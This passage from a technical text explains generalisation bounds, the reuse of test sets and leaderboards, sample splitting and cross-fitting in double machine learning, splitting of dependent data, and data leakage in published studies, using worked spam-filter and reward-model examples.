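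Mutual information can also be infinite when learning is easy. If the engineer estimates the mean load on her server by averaging 10,000 normally distributed measurements, the average is an exact function of continuous data, so $I(S;W)$ is infinite. Yet the gap in squared error is only $2\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a measurement. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) instead bounds the gap using the information between the model and each example. For the average, this information is about $1/(2n)$ nats per example, so the gap is at most 0.005 for any loss between 0 and 1. According to *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors* (2023), this bound can be informative for deterministic algorithms when the original isn't.

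But it fails for an even simpler learner. Suppose a message is spam exactly when its share of capital letters is at or above some unknown threshold, and the engineer sets her threshold at the lowest share among the spam in her sample. Her threshold then equals the share in one of the messages. If shares are continuous, a threshold independent of a message would match that message's share with probability zero, so the information about each single message is infinite too. The learner also isn't differentially private for any $\varepsilon$. Sample compression does give a bound, because one message is enough to rebuild the threshold, and the expected loss is at most 0.0012 with 95% confidence.

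Rounding the threshold to 16 bits would limit the information to 11 nats and the average gap to 0.024. Xu and Raginsky suggest rounding for infinite classes and also analyse adding noise to the training losses. For a neural network that produces features, rounding doesn't help much unless the whole network fits in a short file, as with the compressed language models.

### Priors that depend on the data

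A PAC-Bayes bound covers a model drawn at random from a distribution $\rho$ that may depend on the sample. It compares $\rho$ with a prior $\pi$, a distribution that the engineer fixes in advance. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $\rho$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E_{h\sim\rho}\big[L(h)-\hat L(h)\big]\le\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The best fixed prior is the distribution of models that training would produce over all possible samples. *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (2021) notes that the average divergence from this prior is exactly the mutual information. PAC-Bayes lets the engineer guess a prior and then compute a valid bound from her one sample, and she pays for a poor guess with a larger divergence.

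The prior may depend on the unknown data distribution but not on the sample that enters the bound. She can build it from half of the messages and evaluate the bound on the other half, as *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) describes, which replaces $n$ with $n/2$ in the bound. The final model may still use all the data. Suppose that after 5,000 messages 19,000 words are clear and 1,000 are borderline. Her prior puts each clear word on or off the list with near certainty and includes each borderline word with probability one half. If the final list agrees with the prior on the clear words, the divergence is about 693 nats and the bound on the gap is 0.26. This is larger than the 0.19 from mutual information, but she can compute it, and it holds with 95% confidence. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) finds that such a prior can turn a vacuous bound into a useful one even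 though fewer examples remain to evaluate it.

She can also prepare a list of priors and pick one after seeing the sample, which adds the logarithm of their number if she weights them equally. She can build a prior from the full sample if the procedure is differentially private. *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) argues that a prior that hardly depends on any one example should behave as if it depended only on the distribution. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) shows that such a prior adds the same number of nats as a private choice of class, plus $\ln2$. A feature map trained privately at $\varepsilon=0.1$ could therefore serve as the centre of a prior, adding about 65 nats to the divergence from that prior to the final model.

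Alquier describes another option, which is to give each candidate a prior weight proportional to $e^{-\xi\hat L(h)}$. The ideal prior uses $L(h)$, which nobody can compute, but one can bound the divergence from that prior by a quantity that uses the training losses.

*Generalization of Hamiltonian algorithms* (2024) contains a bound that allows any prior $\pi_S$ computed from the sample. For losses between 0 and 1 and any fixed $\lambda>0$, it implies that the expected gap under $\rho$ is at most

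$$\frac1\lambda\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi_S)+\ln\mathbb E_S\,\mathbb E_{h\sim\pi_S}e^{\lambda(L(h)-\hat L(h))}+\ln\frac1\delta\Big].$$

The middle term measures how much the prior overfits. If the prior puts all its weight on the memorising rule, the divergence is zero but the middle term is $0.4\lambda$, which is $\lambda$ times the rule's true gap of 0.4. The theorem is therefore useful only with a separate bound on that term. The paper derives one for normal priors centred on the output of a stable algorithm.

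### Evidence on repeated use of test sets

In the worst case, accurately estimating the losses of $k$ models requires a test set of order $\sqrt k$ if each model depends on earlier results, and of order $\ln k$ if none does. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reports that computationally efficient methods can't do much better than $\sqrt k$. Researchers had reused the same public test sets for years, so these results suggested that many published improvements might not be real.

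Evidence from practice was more reassuring. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions. Competitors could repeatedly check their models against a public leaderboard, but a separate test set, used only once, decided the final ranking. A comparison of the two rankings showed little evidence of substantial overfitting. Recht and colleagues collected new test images for two standard vision benchmarks. The models' accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on one and 11 to 14% on the other, but their order stayed almost the same. Recht and colleagues attributed most of the drop to differences between the old and new images.

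Recent studies of hyperparameters, the settings that control training, also find mostly small effects. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) finds that overfitting the validation data did no harm in about 60% of searches. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and compared choosing settings on the test set with choosing them on validation data. In 48% of runs on the image benchmark CIFAR-10, choosing on the test set gained nothing, almost always because both methods picked the same settings. In 20 of the 24 comparisons in their main results, choosing on the test set inflated scores, on average, by less than the ordinary variation between runs. Model rankings barely changed when every model was tuned the same way.

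They conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on test data if they disclose it. The experiment supports this only for small searches. Each run chose among 30 settings drawn at random, so the choice reveals at most 3.4 nats about the test data. With 10,000 test examples, theory already limits the average inflation from such a choice to 1.3 percentage points. Neither the experiment nor this limit covers thousands of submissions that respond to earlier scores.

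Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested whether longer searches also reveal little. AI agents used validation scores to improve models on eight tasks, including a reward model for human preferences, for up to several hundred rounds. Another agent summarised each improved strategy in at most 32 tokens, and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the result from this summary and the training data. The fresh agent's result came within 5% of the original validation performance, or exceeded it, in 38 of 41 cases. The three failures were all on image tasks.

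The formal guarantee for these summaries is weak. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, it allows a gap of 0.19, and it covers only the reproduced model. The paper's other experiment has a stronger guarantee. Agents learned only whether each model beat the previous best, and they did at least as well on held-out data as agents that saw full scores. With at most 50 attempts and seven improvements, there are few enough possible sequences of answers to limit the gap to 4.7 percentage points for 5,000 examples. This guarantee applies to classification accuracy but not to the reward model's unbounded log-loss, and it assumes that the agents hadn't seen the validation data in pretraining.

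Bertran and colleagues then gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. The validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Fresh agents given 128-token summaries failed to reproduce all 38 of these results and six of the other 64. This supports the idea that ordinary strategies generalise because they need little information from the validation set.

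Restricting feedback to new records offers less protection when a benchmark has many scores. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, study leaderboards that report the best model under any weighting of several criteria. With a fixed number of criteria, the required test set grows only like $\ln k$, where $k$ is the number of submissions. But once the number of criteria is itself of order $\ln k$, the required size is again of order $\sqrt k$ in the worst case, because a model that isn't the best overall can still be the best under some weighting, and reporting it reveals something about the test set.

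Allouah and Duchi also attacked snapshots of four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria. The attacker submitted thousands of random rules for choosing which of two language models answers each prompt, then used the feedback to combine these rules by majority vote. When the leaderboard released the scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on all criteria, the attacker's final rule came first on the reused test data but not on held-out data in 95% of trials on average. When the leaderboard released only new records in the overall score, this still happened in 49% of trials. The attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has the same problem.

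## Sample splitting and cross-fitting

Sample splitting uses one part of the data to build the hypothesis class or an auxiliary estimate and another part to fit the model. If the examples are independent, a class built from the first part contains no information about the second, so the choice of class adds no term to the bound. However, splitting leaves fewer examples for fitting the model.

Suppose the engineer shuffles her 10,000 messages and builds a class of $M$ rules from the first part, $S_1$. The second part, $S_2$, has $n_2$ messages. For any given outcome of $S_1$, the class is an ordinary fixed list, and $S_2$ is still an independent sample from the original distribution. The classical theorem therefore applies to $S_2$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule in the class satisfies

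$$L(h)\le\hat L_2(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{2n_2}},$$

where $\hat L_2(h)$ is the average loss on $S_2$. The failure probability is at most $\delta$ for every possible $S_1$, so it is at most $\delta$ overall. The argument places no condition on how she builds the class. Her method can be unstable, have infinitely many possible results, or consist of reading the messages and using her judgment, provided she doesn't look at $S_2$.

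A rule that memorises $S_1$ makes no errors on $S_1$ but misclassifies about 40% of the messages in $S_2$. Splitting doesn't improve the rule, but it lets the engineer see how bad the rule is.

### Splitting or a union bound

If the engineer could have built any of $K$ classes with $M$ rules each, the union bound uses all $n$ messages and bounds the gap by $\sqrt{\ln(KM/\delta)/(2n)}$. Splitting the sample in half gives a bound of $\sqrt{\ln(M/\delta)/n}$, which is smaller when $K>M/\delta$. With a million rules per class and $\delta=0.05$, splitting gives the smaller bound if there are more than 20 million possible classes.

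| What the engineer chooses from the data | Union bound, 10,000 messages | Split in half |
|---|---|---|
| One of 1,000 classes with a million rules each | 0.034 | 0.041 |
| Five words out of 20,000 | 0.059 | 0.050 |
| The full word list | 0.83 | 0.017 |

An uneven split changes the comparison. If she builds the class from 2,000 messages and fits on the other 8,000, splitting gives the smaller gap when there are about 67 or more classes.

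These figures compare only the gaps. A word list made from 5,000 messages will usually separate spam less well than one made from 10,000, and the table doesn't include that loss. She could rebuild the list from all 10,000 messages afterwards, but the bound wouldn't cover the new rule. The union bound is therefore a good choice when data are scarce and the possible classes are few enough to count.

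### Choosing predictors before cross-validation

Cross-validation divides the sample into parts called folds. It fits a model on all but one fold, tests it on the fold left out, repeats this for each fold, and averages the results. It estimates the error correctly only if the analyst redoes every step that uses the labels each time, using only the folds on which the model is fitted.

An analyst breaks this rule in a well-known textbook simulation. The data have 50 samples in two equal classes and 5,000 normally distributed predictors that are independent of the class, so every classifier has a true error of 50%. The analyst picks the 100 predictors most correlated with the labels across all 50 samples. She then uses those predictors to cross-validate a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each sample the label of the most similar training sample. Over 50 simulations, the average estimated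 error was 3%.

A rough calculation shows that such a low figure is plausible. The correlation between an irrelevant predictor and 50 labels has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the top 100 out of 5,000 have an average correlation of about 0.34 by chance. Over those 100 predictors, the squared distance between two samples averages about 200 if they belong to the same class and 247 if they don't. The nearest neighbour then has the wrong label only about 2% of the time. The same is true for held-out samples, because their labels helped to select the predictors.

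A union bound is uninformative here, because there are about $e^{487}$ ways to choose 100 predictors from 5,000, and with 50 samples the bound on the gap exceeds 1. Selecting the predictors again for each held-out fold, using only the training folds, solves the problem. Given the training folds, the selected predictors are fixed, so their correlation with the held-out labels averages about zero and the estimated error is close to 50%. The analyst may still drop predictors with low variance beforehand, because that step doesn't use the labels.

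### Cross-fitting

With a single split, only part of the data contributes to the final fit. Cross-fitting repeats the procedure with the roles of the parts swapped. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016) uses it to estimate a single number when the model also contains complicated functions that are not of interest.

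For example, suppose a developer wants to know how much length alone raises the rating of a response. Let $Y$ be the rating, $D$ the length, and $X$ a description of the prompt and the content of the response, with

$$Y=\theta D+g(X)+U,\qquad D=m(X)+V.$$

Here $U$ has mean zero given $X$ and $D$, and $V$ has mean zero given $X$. The aim is $\theta$. The functions $g$ and $m$ are nuisances, which the developer has to estimate first. Cross-fitting with two halves works as follows:

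1. Divide the responses at random into two halves.
2. Train the nuisance models on the first half.
3. Use their predictions on the second half to remove the influence of $X$, and estimate $\theta$ from what remains.
4. Exchange the halves and repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. Average the two estimates of $\theta$.

Every response contributes to the final estimate, but never through a nuisance model that it helped to train. Each half gives an estimate with twice the variance that the full sample would give. The errors of the two estimates are approximately independent, so averaging them removes this loss. With five folds instead of two, each nuisance model also gets 80% of the data. (The engineer can cross-fit her word list too, but she then has two rules, one from each half. A guarantee for both has a gap of 0.019, compared with 0.017 for a single split.)

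The reason to keep the parts separate is a term in the error of $\hat\theta$ that is proportional to

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nV_i\big(\hat g(X_i)-g(X_i)\big).$$

If $\hat g$ comes from other data, each summand has mean zero given those data, because $V_i$ has mean zero given $X_i$. The variance of the average is then of order $1/n$ times the mean squared error of $\hat g$, so it is negligible once $\hat g$ is accurate. Training $\hat g$ on the same responses makes $\hat g(X_i)$ depend on $Y_i$ and therefore on $V_i$, so the summands no longer have mean zero.

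Chernozhukov and colleagues construct an example in which a very accurate nuisance estimate makes the confidence interval for $\theta$ unreliable. Each fitted value $\hat g(X_i)$ lies a small part of the way from the true $g(X_i)$ to the observed $Y_i$. With 10,000 responses, 2.5% of the way is consistent with their formula. If the developer knows $m$, her estimate of $\theta$ is 2.5% too small. When $\theta$ and the variances of $U$ and $V$ all equal 1, the standard error is 1%, so her 95% confidence interval contains the true value less than 30% of the time. In their simulation of this kind of overfitting, cross-fitting removed the bias without noticeably increasing the spread of the estimates.

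A developer who doesn't split has to bound this average for every function that $\hat g$ could be, which again requires limiting the complexity of a class. Chernozhukov and colleagues give an example from earlier work on a related model in which $s$ terms are enough to approximate the nuisance function. The theory requires $s^2$ to be much smaller than $n$ without splitting, but only $s$ to be much smaller than $n$ with it. For 10,000 observations, that means well below 100 terms without splitting and well below 10,000 with it.

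### Orthogonal losses

Cross-fitting doesn't remove errors that a nuisance model would make on any data. Flexible methods are restricted toward simpler functions to avoid overfitting, which biases their predictions. Suppose the developer subtracts $\hat g(X)$ from each rating and regresses the remainder on length. An error $e(X)=g(X)-\hat g(X)$ shifts her estimate of $\theta$ by $\mathbb E[D\,e(X)]/\mathbb E[D^2]$, which halves if the error halves.

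An orthogonal loss is one for which small nuisance errors have no first-order effect on the final estimate. For the length problem, Chernozhukov and colleagues take one from Robinson (1988):

$$\big(Y-\ell(X)-\theta\,(D-m(X))\big)^2,\qquad\ell(X)=\mathbb E[Y\mid X].$$

The developer predicts both the rating and the length from $X$, subtracts the predictions, and regresses one residual on the other. Suppose her nuisance estimates are $\ell+a$ and $m+b$, where the errors $a$ and $b$ are functions of $X$. The residuals are then $\theta V+U-a$ and $V-b$. Since $U$ and $V$ have mean zero given $X$, every term with a single error averages to zero, and with unlimited data for the regression

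$$\hat\theta-\theta=\frac{\mathbb E[ab]-\theta\,\mathbb E[b^2]}{\mathbb E[V^2]+\mathbb E[b^2]}.$$

With the orthogonal loss, only products of nuisance errors remain. If $\theta=1$, $\mathbb E[V^2]=1$, $\mathbb E[m(X)^2]=1$, and every nuisance error has a root mean square of 0.05, the orthogonal loss gives an error of at most 0.005, compared with up to 0.025 for the simpler regression. Halving the nuisance errors reduces these bounds to about 0.001 and 0.0125.

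This explains the usual requirement that nuisance errors shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$. Their products then shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$, the order of the sampling error, so a standard confidence interval remains valid for large samples. With 10,000 responses, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1, and many flexible methods can achieve errors well below that. For this loss, a very accurate model of length can compensate for a poorer model of ratings, but not the reverse, because $\mathbb E[b^2]$ appears on its own.

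A second orthogonal construction applies when the question is how people would respond to a treatment $t$, such as a longer response. Let $\hat m(x,t)$ be the predicted outcome for a person with features $x$, and $\hat p(x,t)$ the estimated probability that such a person gets the treatment. The doubly robust formula combines the two:

$$\hat Y(t)=\hat m(x,t)+\frac{\mathbf 1[T=t]\,\big(Y-\hat m(x,t)\big)}{\hat p(x,t)},$$

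where $T$ is the treatment the person actually got. Suppose the true mean outcome is 0.6 and the true probability is 0.5, but the estimates are 0.7 and 0.45. Relying on the outcome model alone gives an error of 0.1. Weighting the observed outcomes by $1/\hat p$ alone gives an error of 0.067. For the combined formula the average error is 0.011 in size.

*An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) compares these three methods, with and without cross-fitting, on 10,000 simulated datasets.

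| Method | Cross-fitting | Bias, in standard deviations of the estimate | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust (orthogonal) | Yes | 0.08 | 94.5% |
| Doubly robust (orthogonal) | No | 0.23 | 91.1% |
| Outcome model only | Yes | 0.98 | 83.4% |
| Outcome model only | No | 1.06 | 81.5% |
| Weighting only | Yes | 0.90 | 85.1% |
| Weighting only | No | 0.89 | 85.3% |

Orthogonality mattered more than cross-fitting in this simulation, and cross-fitting barely helped the methods that weren't orthogonal. In the overfitting example above, orthogonality alone wouldn't have been enough.

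*Orthogonal Statistical Learning* (Foster and Syrgkanis, 2019) extends the approach from single numbers to whole hypothesis classes. Foster and Syrgkanis estimate the nuisance $g$ on one half of the data, then fit the target model $h$ on the other half with a loss that depends on the estimate of $g$. Their theorem assumes only that the method for fitting $h$ has a guarantee for each fixed value of the nuisance, so it relies on the same conditional argument as the engineer's split. The hypothesis class does not have to contain the true model.

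A loss is orthogonal if the expected loss $L(h,g)$ has a zero cross-derivative in the model $h$ and the nuisance $g$ at the best model and the true nuisance. A small change in $g$ then leaves the gradient in $h$ at that point unchanged to first order. With an orthogonal loss, a nuisance error of size $R$ adds a term to the excess loss over the best model in the class. This term is of order $R^4$ if the loss is strongly convex in the predictions, as squared error is, and of order $R^2$ otherwise.

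With 10,000 examples and $R=0.1$, these terms are 0.0001 and 0.01 before constants. They equal $1/n$ and $1/\sqrt n$, the usual rates for classes with a fixed number of parameters, so a nuisance error of order $n^{-1/4}$ is small enough in both cases. The nuisance error can be larger when the target class is richer. If the loss is strongly convex and the excess loss would shrink only like $1/\sqrt n$ even with a known nuisance, $R$ can be of order $n^{-1/8}$, or about 0.32 with 10,000 examples. These results bound expected loss and don't provide confidence intervals. Orthogonal losses are available for many problems, including missing data, the choice of treatment policies, and reward models that use raters' response times.

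### Stable methods without a split

Chen, Syrgkanis and Austern (2022), in *Debiased Machine Learning without Sample-Splitting for Stable Estimators*, argue that splitting wastes data when the nuisance method is stable. They keep the orthogonal loss and the $n^{-1/4}$ requirement but train the nuisance models on the full sample. Instead of independence, they require that replacing one training example changes the nuisance-dependent terms of the estimate by less than order $1/\sqrt n$ on average. This is much weaker than the order-$1/n$ stability that the generalisation bounds for fitted classes needed to be useful.

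Bagging can meet this condition with almost any base method. If each random subsample contains $m$ of the $n$ examples, each example appears in a fraction $m/n$ of the subsamples, so replacing it changes the combined prediction by about $m/n$. This change is of smaller order than $1/\sqrt n$ when $m$ is much smaller than $\sqrt n$. With 10,000 examples, each subsample would have well under 100.

Such small subsamples make the nuisance models less accurate. For bagged nearest-neighbour regression, part of the error is of order $m^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the intrinsic dimension of the inputs. If $m$ is below $\sqrt n$, the guaranteed error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$ only when $d$ is less than 2, so the proof covers this method only for inputs that are close to one-dimensional.

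Chen and colleagues simulated a model like the one for response length, with 1,000 datasets per setting. The table shows the coverage of 95% intervals for bagged nearest neighbours with one control variable.

| Sample size | Subsample size | Without cross-fitting | With two-fold cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $n^{0.49}$ | 91.7% | 86.6% |
| 1,000 | $n^{0.49}$ | 94.6% | 92.2% |
| 1,000 | $n^{10/11}$ | 88.3% | 84.9% |
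| 1,000 | $n$ | 0% | 81.7% |

The results favour using the full sample when the method is stable, especially for small samples. But they probably make cross-fitting look worse than it is, because each nuisance model had only half the data, and five or ten folds would have given it more. In the last row, every subsample is the whole sample, so the nearest neighbour of each training example is the example itself. The model therefore reproduces every training value and all the residuals are zero, which made the estimate miss the true effect by 0.5 in every run.

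They also construct a case where replacing one training point changes the result by exactly order $1/\sqrt n$ and the guarantee fails. In this case, a nearest-neighbour classifier makes no errors on its training points but misclassifies about $1/(2n)$ of new points. The final estimate multiplies these errors by $\sqrt n$, so the gap between training and new data is about $1/(2\sqrt n)$, the same order as ordinary sampling error.

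### Splitting dependent data

The conditional argument requires the second part of the data to be independent of the first, and random halves of dependent data don't satisfy this. Suppose the engineer randomly splits into halves the sample in which 1,000 distinct messages each appear ten times. A message in the second half has at least one copy in the first half with probability 99.8%. The memorising rule then misclassifies about 0.08% of the second half, although its true error is 40%.

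Splitting by group solves this problem. The engineer keeps all copies of a message in the same part, and a developer keeps all labels from one rater together. If the groups are independent, the conditional argument holds again. But even after a correct split, labels within a group still depend on one another, so the developer has to compute her standard errors from each rater's average.

Splitting by rater also leaves the same prompts in the training and test sets. If 100 raters each judge the same 100 prompts, the developer can hold out 20 raters and 20 prompts. She trains on the $80\times80=6{,}400$ labels that involve neither, tests on the $20\times20=400$ labels that involve both, and discards the other 3,200. With the loss variances used earlier for raters and prompts, the average loss on the 400 test labels is about as precise as an average over 47 independent labels. She can use all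 the labels by dividing the raters and the prompts into five groups each and holding out every pair of groups in turn, but this takes 25 training runs.

Data ordered in time need a different split, because a random one can lead the engineer to choose a rule that does worse on later data. In the mail stream where spam campaigns make up 1% of messages, suppose one rule assigns a message to a campaign exactly when the nearest training message in time belongs to one, and another always predicts normal traffic. On a random half of the stream, the first rule is wrong about 0.26% of the time and the second 1%. On messages long after the training data, the first is wrong about 2% of the time and the second still 1%.

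The engineer should train on an earlier block, skip $k$ messages, and test on a later block. By the definition of $\beta(k)$, treating the two blocks as independent changes the probability of any event by at most $\beta(k)$. A guarantee that would fail with probability $\delta$ on an independent test block therefore fails with probability at most $\delta+\beta(k)$. For this stream, a gap of 50 messages makes $\beta(k)$ about 0.0001. This method adds $\beta(k)$ to the failure probability only once, whereas the blocking proof adds it for every block.

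For cross-fitting, a test block in the middle of the stream needs a gap on each side, and the added failure probability is at most $3\beta(k)$. With ten blocks of 1,000 messages and gaps of 50, each training run loses at most 100 of its 9,000 messages. Some of the training data come from after the test block, which is acceptable for estimating a constant quantity but not for measuring how well a model predicts the future. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, call that mistake temporal leakage.

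A gap doesn't remove dependence within the test block, so the block's effective sample size can still be much smaller than its number of messages. A gap also doesn't help with drift or with regimes that last longer than the gap, as in the stream that switches regime once in a million messages.

On a network, the engineer can remove from the training set every observation linked to a test observation. Removing only direct neighbours may not be enough. In the circle of 10,000 voters, the correlation between two people's votes falls by a factor of three with each step between them. If the engineer removes only a test voter's two direct neighbours, the training set still contains votes that have a correlation of 0.11 with the test vote. Removing three voters on each side reduces the highest correlation to 0.012.

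Leaving out neighbours can also remove most of the training data. If each comparison shares a prompt, response or rater with 30 others, and the developer tests on a random tenth of the comparisons, about 96% of the rest have a neighbour in the test set and would be left out. She would lose fewer by choosing test sets whose members are linked mostly to each other. The test comparisons would then be more dependent on one another, so she would still need to use their effective sample size.

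All these splits require the analyst to know what depends on what. Kapoor and Narayanan consider the general problem hard because researchers often don't know the dependence structure. They also point out that sharing units between training and test sets is not leakage if the claim is about data with the same dependence. A random split is therefore suitable for a reward model that will be used only for the raters whose labels trained it, provided those labels are otherwise independent.

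### Leakage in published research

Leakage is a spurious relationship between the predictors and the outcome that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. It usually makes a model look more accurate than it is. Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields that found leakage in 294 papers. They call this a lower bound, partly because most of the reviewers read only the papers, not the code. Their eight types of leakage include selecting features on the full dataset, duplicates across the split, and dependence between training and test samples. For example, one study that predicted gene mutations from tissue images had the same patients in its training and test sets, although its claim was about new patients.

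By May 2024, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list kept by researchers at Princeton University, included 648 papers affected by leakage, identified by 41 reviews across 30 fields. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, an article in the same researchers' newsletter, AI Snake Oil, suggests that this is a vast underestimate, because systematic checks in many fields find leakage in most of the studies they sample.

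The list supports this claim fairly well. Twenty of the 41 reviews state how many papers they examined, and together they found errors in 560 of 1,014, or 55%. In 11 of those 20 reviews, more than half the papers had errors. One review of legal research accounts for 156 of the 560, and without it the share falls to 48%. Researchers are more likely to check a field where they suspect problems, so these reviews are not a random sample of science. Some of the errors are unrelated to splitting, such as using a patient's blood-pressure medication to predict high blood pressure.

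Kapoor and Narayanan measured how much leakage changed the results of research on predicting civil wars, where four papers in leading political science journals had claimed that complex models clearly outperformed logistic regression. In three of the papers, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, or reused a dataset prepared that way. The fourth used predictors that were proxies for the outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan could not have found these errors without examining the code. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression in any of the four papers.
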